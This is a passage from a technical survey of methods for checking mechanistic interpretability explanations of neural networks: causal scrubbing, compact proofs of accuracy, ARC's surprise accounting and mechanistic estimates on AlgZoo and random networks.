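| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run normally | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Three of those heads act as if they saw only the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
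| 5. The previous-token head has typical and atypical contexts | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The first refinement accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The attention patterns come from another text, so the induction heads can't use how those patterns vary with context. The second refinement adds one more token of history, in case the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match.

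Three first-layer heads still caused problems because they attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The positions of those copies vary between texts, so an attention pattern from another text is useless. The third refinement lets these heads and the previous-token head run normally, which recovers 91% but leaves their behaviour unexplained. Copies of a token have the same content, so the fourth refinement computes the three heads' contribution to the queries as if they attended only to the current token. It applies the second refinement's stricter rules to everything else and recovers 86%.

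The fifth refinement concerns the previous-token head, which often attends to tokens other than the previous one around apostrophes, quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops. The researchers classed these positions as atypical and swapped attention patterns only between positions of the same class. This brought the score to 89%.

From the first refinement on, the shortfalls for queries, keys and values add up to within three percentage points of the combined shortfall. In the second refinement, for example, they are 13, 9 and 3 points, and the combined shortfall is 24. An analyst could therefore see which part of the hypothesis contributed most to the shortfall and predict roughly how much fixing it would gain.

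The unexplained share fell from 65% to 38%, 24% and 9% over the first three refinements. We can't extrapolate from these figures to what more effort would achieve, because nobody measured the length of each hypothesis or the time it took. The remaining 11% includes differences within the atypical class, since the previous-token head behaves differently at a full stop than after "a". The hypotheses also mainly specify which information reaches the induction heads, with little detail about how the heads use it.

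Some of the people who had proposed the standard account guessed roughly how low it would score when the researchers described the experiment to them.

### A network that checks brackets

The second study used a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It is right 99.99% of the time on random strings, of which 26% are balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets (the count test), and the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left (the depth test).

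The researchers already had an informal explanation from earlier work. Two heads pass on the result of the count test and a third passes on the result of the depth test. All three ultimately rely on a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string.

The table gives the scrubbed loss for six versions of this explanation. The third column is the published score, which measures loss recovered against a baseline of 4.30, the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the strings. The last column recalculates the score with a baseline of 0.573, the loss from giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced.

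| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered, shuffled baseline | Recovered, constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count test, one the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The two count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Adds where the count heads get the proportion and how it is encoded | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Instead adds what the depth head reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
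| Same, with a more accurate formula for the proportion | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| All the detail about both tests | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Adding the check on the first bracket made the hypothesis more accurate and raised its score. The earlier score of 88% did not show that anything was missing, because strings that pass one test tend to pass the others too.

Adding detail to the hypothesis then lowered the score, most of all for the depth head. This head detects evidence of imbalance anywhere in the string, and the method now filled each of up to 40 positions from a different string. If each position had a 2% chance of carrying misleading evidence, 55% of balanced strings with 40 positions would contain some. A hypothesis that is nearly right about each position can therefore do badly overall. The loss on balanced strings was 3.61, reflecting how often the scrubbed network misclassified them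 as unbalanced.

Part of the error came from assuming that the first-layer head attends only to brackets from its own position onwards. It also attends a little to earlier ones, and correcting for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. When the researchers combined the detailed accounts of both tests, the final loss was 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses of 0.53 and 0.68. Some of what remains may come from another head, which seems to detect certain depth failures and pass them on by a route that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the network's MLPs turn proportions into the results of the two tests.

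### How 72% can be worse than guessing

The most detailed hypothesis scored 72%, but its loss of 1.22 is more than twice that of the constant guess. On the published scale, the constant guess would score 87%. The researchers pointed out this problem themselves in a later comment, where they gave the final score first as 80% and then as 72%. The 72% figure is correct, since it equals (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30 and matches the original results.

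The score is generous because the shuffled baseline is very bad. The network is extremely confident, and shuffling makes it wrong on 39% of strings, with a loss of about 11 nats on each. Any hypothesis that avoids most of these confident mistakes recovers most of the loss. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, including its confidence. They warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

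In their comment, the researchers argue that the result is still informative. The scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expect that rescaling its outputs to a more suitable confidence would give a much lower loss than the constant guess. They did not run this test, but the published accuracy partly supports them. The scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If it gave every answer with 82% confidence, its loss would be 0.47, a little better than the constant guess's 0.573. A colleague replied that, without a very thorough justification, they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about a result worse than a constant.

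A control experiment shows that a high score can be weak evidence for one particular claim. The hypothesis that the count heads rely on the first-layer head scored 88%. When the researchers replaced that head's contribution to the count heads with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, so only the four-point difference supports this part of the explanation.

The induction scores may have a milder version of the same problem. Induction heads run on an unrelated text may promote words from that text, so the baseline of 0.213 is probably higher than the loss would be if the heads contributed nothing.

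### Why more detail can lower the score

The least informative hypothesis about the bracket network is that its output indicates whether the string is balanced. This hypothesis has a single node and permits only swaps between whole strings with the same answer, so the loss doesn't change and the score is 100%. It would get the same score for any network that solves the task, however that network works.

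Each detail added to a hypothesis permits more swaps, any of which can expose a mistake. For example, a hypothesis about the depth head's input at every position lets the method take the input at each position from a different string. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between equally specific hypotheses. A detailed hypothesis that scores 72% may reflect more understanding than a vague one that scores 93%, just as the fourth account of induction explains more than the third despite its lower score.

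However, nobody has a good measure of specificity, so researchers can't plot a proper fidelity curve of score against detail. *Causal scrubbing*, an appendix published with the method, suggests limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, but doesn't develop the idea.

Extra detail can also raise the score for the wrong reason. When the researchers further split the depth head's input at each position into contributions from different components, and drew these from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the strings had diluted the misleading evidence at each position, just as averaging noisy measurements reduces the noise. The researchers did not accept the improvement as legitimate. The more detailed hypothesis also permits drawing all the contributions from the same string, which gives 77% again.

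### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests of causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings were known in advance. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the method scored 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Hypotheses that amounted to the same calculation got nearly equal losses, and the loss rose with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong. The method also approved some false hypotheses, mostly when the program itself made mistakes.

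The three-digit network shows how this can happen. Suppose B really checks whether the second digit is above 5, and all digits are equally likely. The network then wrongly answers no whenever the first digit is 3 or less and the second is 4 or 5, which is 8% of the time. The hypothesis that B's threshold is 3 is false, but the scrubbed network also makes mistakes 8% of the time. The swaps correct some of the original mistakes and introduce an equal number elsewhere, so the average doesn't change.

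In one published example, a program adds up a list of numbers and always makes the total too large by 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. According to a false hypothesis, the program ignores this number. Swapping it for the last number of another list changes nothing half the time, so the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases the swap lowers the total by 2, which removes the error, and in another quarter it raises the total by 2, which makes the error 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Using squared error as the loss would reveal the problem, because its average would rise from 4 to 6.

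A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix describes a game in which a network is given a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and answer "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points.

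Suppose the hypothesis is that the network guesses in easy mode but computes the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, the method can substitute any easy input on which the network guesses 1. Half of the network's hard-mode answers become correct guesses, and its average score rises to about 2.6 points. An analyst could use a gain like this to hide the damage from leaving out a mechanism the network needs.

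The method also has the limitation that it tests each node of a hypothesis only by its output. If one node stands for "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes whichever sorting algorithm the network uses, because they all give the same result. To tell two algorithms apart, an analyst has to split the node into their intermediate steps, which makes the hypothesis more specific and more likely to score lower. The distinction matters because two procedures that agree on all the test data may behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

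### Checking single inputs and inviting an adversary

The simplest remedy for errors that cancel is to compare the loss on each input before and after scrubbing. In the example with the list of numbers, the average loss is the same, but the loss on half the inputs changes by 2.

Chan and colleagues chose not to require this because the explanation would then have to account for noise, which is much the same reason Vaintrob rejected exact matching. Even an untrained network would need a long explanation. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a critic replied that a mechanism with no average effect on the test data could determine how the network behaves on new data, so a good explanation should include it. The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. The average is enough to explain why a network performs well on one dataset, but not to predict how it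 will behave on other data.

The appendix proposes a stronger remedy, which lets an adversary add details to the hypothesis. The method then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the additions permit. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the hash game, the adversary would add that the game mode matters. Hard inputs could then replace only other hard inputs, and the average would fall from about 2.6 points to the true 0.25.

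This doesn't catch every false hypothesis. In the list example, the adversary can only restrict which lists may exchange their last number. Within any such group, swaps from 1 to −1 are as common as swaps from −1 to 1, so the average error is always 2. A commenter suggested letting the adversary choose the single worst swap that the hypothesis permits. If the adversary always substitutes 1, the error is 4 on half of the lists and 2 on the rest. The average is then 3, which shows that the hypothesis is false. But the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, so it may be a poor guide for improving one.

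The adversarial approach also has an unsolved problem. The adversary may want to divide the network's computation into different steps from those in the original hypothesis, and nobody knows a general way to combine two incompatible divisions. ARC had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. The researchers suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

### What became of the method

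Critics of causal scrubbing have worried that it is too strict about which circuits count as real. One of its developers replied that a hypothesis predicts that all the swaps it permits are harmless, so if they do harm, the hypothesis is at least partly wrong. That argument doesn't show how wrong a hypothesis with a middling score is. In another comment a few months after publication, a member of the Redwood Research team wrote that their biggest regret about the project was not knowing what the numbers meant. The commenter proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

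The same author later said the method was valuable mainly for its negative results, which helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. The author thought no one had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and there had been little follow-up work.

Causal scrubbing is still a standard test for validating circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it as one of two popular approaches, along with the interchange interventions of causal abstraction, and estimates that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. Researchers can use resample ablation without writing down a full hypothesis, but they then test only which components matter, not what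 they compute.

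## Small trained networks: proofs and estimates of accuracy

A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing when errors cancel in the average score. If a network is small enough, researchers can use an explanation to prove how often the network is right across all possible inputs. They can also use the explanation to estimate that accuracy from the weights, which is less strict than a proof.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

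Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an explanation and write a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They then prove that, for every network of the same design,

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

Running C on one network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument that C is always valid is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of operations needed to run C.

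A program that always returns zero gives a valid bound on accuracy with no computation, while one that runs the network on every input finds the exact accuracy but needs an enormous amount of computation. With a good explanation, a program can skip most of the inputs and still give a useful bound. Where the explanation leaves something open, the researchers must assume whatever would lower accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation. They judge the result by how much computation it takes and by its tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy.

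### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no neurons. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time. There are only 16.8 million possible sequences, so the researchers could compute the exact accuracy and compare every bound with it.

In their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest gets about 53% of the attention even if the other three are all just one below it. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

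The head's output is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so being right on simple sequences can guarantee that the network is right on mixed ones. For example, the network must be right on 5, 20, 9, 12 if it is right on every sequence that has 20 as its largest number, ends in 12 and contains at most one other value from the original, such as 5, 20, 5, 12 or 9, 20, 9, 12. The program therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers.

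Proofs that need less computation check only two numbers at a time and rely on more of the explanation. For instance, some replace the full table of how strongly each number attends to each other number with a simple rule based on the size of the number receiving attention. The table below shows averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of values that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation's structure is right.

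| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Same, with sums bounded more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, with the cheapest shortcuts | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

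The three-number proof needs about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The next reduction in computation is only sixteenfold and lowers the bound by 25 points. For an analyst who starts with the proofs that need the least computation, the bound therefore rises steeply at first, but the last few points require vastly more computation.

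At about two million operations, however, the bound depends much more on the reasoning than on the computation. The difference between 34.9% and 70.2% comes from a better way to bound a sum. Suppose two terms both depend on a number y. When y is small, they are 10 and 0, and when y is large, they are 0 and 10. Their sum is always 10, but if the analyst minimizes each term separately, the guaranteed sum is only 0, because y is allowed to be large in one term and small in the other. Moving the average effect of y from the second term into the first before minimizing gives the correct answer, 10.

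This improvement doubled the bound without changing the network or the account of how it works. A low bound may therefore result from a clumsy proof, even when the explanation is good. Some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed only about 57 correct answers among the 16.8 million sequences.

### How small errors add up

The table of attention between numbers is a product of several weight matrices. It very nearly follows the rule that attention depends only on the size of the attended number. The part of the table that follows this rule is about 600 times as strong as the next largest part, so replacing the table with the rule introduces little error.

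Multiplying the matrices takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately. They then had to assume that the separate errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

Suppose a network's output contains 10,000 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, their sum is typically around 100. In the worst case it is 10,000. An analyst who can't rule out the worst case has to use a figure a hundred times too large. Ruling it out requires proving that the errors have no common pattern, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short proof of this exists. They call this problem compounding structureless noise. It could make a proof about a deep network fail even if researchers understood every layer well.

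The bounds do partly reflect fidelity. Among proofs that use the simple attention rule, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention followed the rule more closely, though the proofs were equally long. In the clearest case, closeness to the rule accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

### Adding numbers and combining permutations

The transformers in that study had no neurons, which are harder to summarise because they are nonlinear. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 50 and 20 give 11. Earlier work had found that these networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but had worked out what the neurons do to those waves only by running them on every possible input.

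Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons jointly approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

The integral runs from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, k is a frequency, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, as when approximating an integral by hand.

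The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, which limits the error. The height of each rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that covers all inputs at once. For the main network, this bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5%.

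The guarantee is 11 to 16 times too loose because it ignores cancellation. Where the rectangles overlap, they count some area twice, which partly makes up for gaps elsewhere, but the researchers had no efficient way to prove by how much. The guarantee also covers only the neurons' approximation of the integral, not the whole network's accuracy.

The work also exposed a gap in the accepted explanation, which implied that the network would only weakly favor the right answer for certain pairs a and b. A formula without this weakness explains 98% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 86% for the accepted one. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer for exactly those pairs.

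Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had proposed different algorithms for this kind of network.

In their own explanation, the score a network gives a candidate answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. An idealised network with this property treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so one run is enough to check it. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than this limit, the real network must also choose it.

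This check took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, with about half of the networks having bounds close to 100% and the rest having bounds of zero. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. Some, for example, were missing part of a sum that the algorithm requires. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such departures. This figure is biased slightly upward, because the researchers identified the departures by looking at networks whose bounds had failed.

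The explanation based on cosets (subsets of the permutations that a neuron responds to in the same way) gave a bound of zero for every network. This doesn't refute the explanation, since the bound may have been looser than necessary, and the researchers accept that the explanation contains real observations. Interventions on the networks had been even less informative. Earlier researchers had intervened on neurons and got results consistent with the coset explanation, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also got consistent results when they repeated these interventions on a network where that explanation could not be true.

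### Proofs for language models

Researchers had to design each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. A proof can follow the reconstruction through the network layer by layer, using

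error at this layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose that K is 2 and that each layer adds an error of 0.1. The bound after ten layers is about 102, although no layer contributed more than 0.1 of its own.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The recipe treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplies just 30% of the neuron's total input from features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

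The penalty made the strongest features more useful on their own. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full set, compared with 10% without the penalty. A heavier penalty halved the loss recovered by the full set. The bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but too loose to guarantee anything for the whole model.

Other researchers have studied larger models by proving more limited claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves claims about mechanisms in pretrained transformers, but only for inputs within a small distance of one chosen input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) uses automated solvers to check circuits in a model of GPT-2's size. Before the check, Somani removes the model's normalisation, replaces the attention heads in the circuit with short programs, and adjusts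 how their outputs are used, so the proof applies to the altered model.

In Somani's results, a circuit with three connections passed the check for matching quotation marks, but for the nearly identical task of matching brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs will not scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it has to cover every way parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones. Even in pure mathematics, it is often too hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect this to be true.

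ARC's alternative is to assume there is no pattern until someone points one out. The best guess for the share of zeros among the decimal digits of π is then a tenth, and a newly discovered pattern would change that guess. Applied to a network, this approach gives a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's average performance that the analyst deduces from the weights rather than extrapolating from sampled outputs. An analyst who knows only that a network chooses among ten answers might estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is a mechanistic estimate but a very poor one.

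In the example with 10,000 errors of +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10,000, but the estimate would be zero, with a typical deviation of 100. ARC tested this approach on the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. ARC roughly followed the three-number proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

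The disadvantage of an estimate is that it comes with no guarantee of accuracy. It may be badly wrong without any warning if the network contains a harmful mechanism that the analyst missed. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure.

### Surprise accounting

ARC judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares their squared error with that of random sampling at the same computing cost. The other, surprise accounting, is meant to show whether an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits, where an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads carries one. The total is

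total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

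| What the analyst has noticed | Explanation | Still unexplained | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates are arranged | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, how the AND and OR gates are arranged | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is like a coin flip, so 256 of them carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of that surprise. The final row gives the whole explanation. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one half always outputs TRUE, which makes the OR output TRUE.

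The third row is a small example of effort that produces results late. Fifteen more observations about NOT gates reduce the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and seven more about AND and OR gates then reduce it by 84 bits. Someone watching only the total would have had little reason to continue after the NOT gates.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training can make a network behave in a very unlikely way, but only to the extent that it selected the weights for that behaviour. If the explanation leaves no more surprise than training can account for, there is no reason to expect a better one. This standard also penalises an explanation that only states the network's accuracy, because the stated number counts as surprise.

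### A network with ten parameters

ARC's AlgZoo collection includes a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In a sequence of two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one. The network for this case has two neurons and ten weights. After each number, it updates both neurons using their previous values and the new number, and sets negative results to zero. At the end, it computes a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. It is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs drawn from a normal distribution.

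ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand. In this version, the neurons end up holding max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y), so whichever is positive shows which number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing, and they explained its accuracy as follows:

1. They rescaled the neurons so that the weights on the incoming numbers became +1 and −1, which does not change the network's answers.
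2. They checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights between the neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size.
3. From these facts they proved that the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers specific to that wedge.
4. In four wedges, checking which of a and b is larger was enough to prove that the network is always right.
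5. The other two wedges contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes. There a and b are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

All the mistakes happen in those last two wedges. The network changes its answer where ax = by, which is not quite the line x = y. The angle between the two lines is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Every direction from the origin is equally likely under a normal distribution, so the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle of 2π:

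error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate and took only a few operations to compute. Sampling does much worse here, since 13,000 random pairs would contain no mistakes 37% of the time.

In the surprise accounting for this explanation, the checks in step 2 add 14 bits, one for each sign and size. The four comparisons in step 4 add 4 bits. The two near-equalities in step 5 add 11 bits each, because two numbers would agree to one part in 2¹¹ by chance about once in 2¹¹ tries. Almost nothing is left unexplained, so the total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits.

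ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal, so it considers the network fully understood. But nobody measured the amount of optimisation separately, so the match is ARC's judgement. The only firm limit is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight takes up 32 bits.

### Where the effort stops paying off

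The ten-parameter analysis goes through the wedges one at a time. Each wedge corresponds to a pattern of which neurons are on at each step. Two neurons over two steps have at most 16 patterns, and only six occur.

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. AlgZoo's network for sequences of ten numbers has 16 neurons, so in principle there are 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most of them probably never occur, but a case-by-case analysis would still be infeasible. It would also fail the surprise test, because at one bit per case it would soon use more bits than the network's 432 weights contain.

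The network for three numbers has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries, where different parts of the network behave in nearly the same way. They produced two estimates using different amounts of compute and found that they could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

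The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. Since ARC's researchers could not go through the cases, they looked for neurons with recognisable functions. They began with two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the sequence 3, 8, 5, they take these values:

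| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The sum of these two neurons is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). Three more neurons build on them. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out one recent number when finding the largest. Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 8, 5, the maximum without the 8 is 5.

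Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. It needs 22 neurons, though, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must work at least partly in some other way. ARC lists three obstacles to going further:

- The five neurons they identified have few important connections, but most of the other eleven are densely connected.
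- For most of the trained network's neurons, they found no counterpart in the hand-built one.
- Their descriptions of the neurons are approximate, and they did not keep track of the errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons.

The imitation also doesn't explain the trained network's accuracy, because it makes mistakes on only 1% of sequences, while the trained network makes mistakes on 4.7%. An analyst who used the imitation's accuracy as an estimate of the trained network's would be wrong by 3.7 percentage points. Estimating the accuracy by running the trained network on about 33 random sequences would give a typical error of the same size.

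Sampling quickly becomes more accurate with more runs. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 2.9 million and give a typical error of 0.7 points. To match that, a mechanistic estimate would need to have no larger an error and use no more computation. ARC says that matching sampling on this network or most of AlgZoo's other larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

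### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to noticeably change the network's accuracy, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions.

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their values depend on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula based on these three accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the neurons' inputs from the previous step. But the reader had worked out only part of how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at large parts of the network.

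The other reader studied how the whole network responds to the two largest numbers. The network's state moves along a spiral over time, so its position on the spiral records when a number arrived. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so an explanation can't ignore the densely connected neurons.

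ARC asked whether this account could become an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out which neurons are on at each step and combined the steps into a single linear map for each pair of positions. This was progress but did not produce an estimate.

The reader found that the network is right 100% of the time when every number except the two largest is set to zero. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which this analysis left out. An account of the two largest numbers can explain why the network usually succeeds, but it can't predict an accuracy of 95.3%.

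The challenge still appears to be open. ARC regards its analysis of these networks as preparation for an algorithm that would produce estimates without anyone identifying neurons by hand. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have since outperformed sampling with such an algorithm, but on wide networks with random weights.

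## Wide random networks: computing the average output from the weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and its neurons have no functions for an analyst to identify. An algorithm can still estimate the network's average output from the weights, without running the network. ARC started with random networks because every trained network begins as one. As with AlgZoo, ARC compares its mechanistic estimates with those from random sampling.

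### A conjecture about every budget

The matching sampling principle, which ARC published in November 2025, is a conjecture about how fast the error of a mechanistic estimate can fall as compute grows. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let x be a random input. An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π of the network's structure and a tolerance ε, and returns a guess at the average output. In a first version of the principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π at most about as long as the list of weights, such that for every ε:

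- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random runs. Because the same explanation must work for every ε, the principle bounds the whole fidelity curve. If an estimator's error had a floor, like the floors fitted to sparse autoencoders, sampling would become more accurate than the estimator at some budget, and the principle would be false for that estimator. The principle would also be false for an estimator that improved only when the analysis was nearly complete.

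This version fails because π can simply state the average output, so ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now give the average over x for a randomly drawn c, and π can't depend on c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, each with its own average, which is too many for an explanation of reasonable length to list. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, not on every one, because a context could encode an arbitrary program that the explanation has no information about.

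ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 observed 1s and keeps the explanation's average of 0 for the other inputs. ARC wants estimates that still hold for a model that behaves well only on the inputs people test, so it accepts a rule that looks perverse.

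ARC uses an example to explain why it expects an estimator with this handicap to keep up with sampling. A logical circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. ARC argues that a gap this unlikely must have a cause. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then lists those ten bits, and G checks the combinations one at a time, counting each unchecked one as a half. After 512 checks its typical error is 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs, and after 1,024 checks it has the exact answer.

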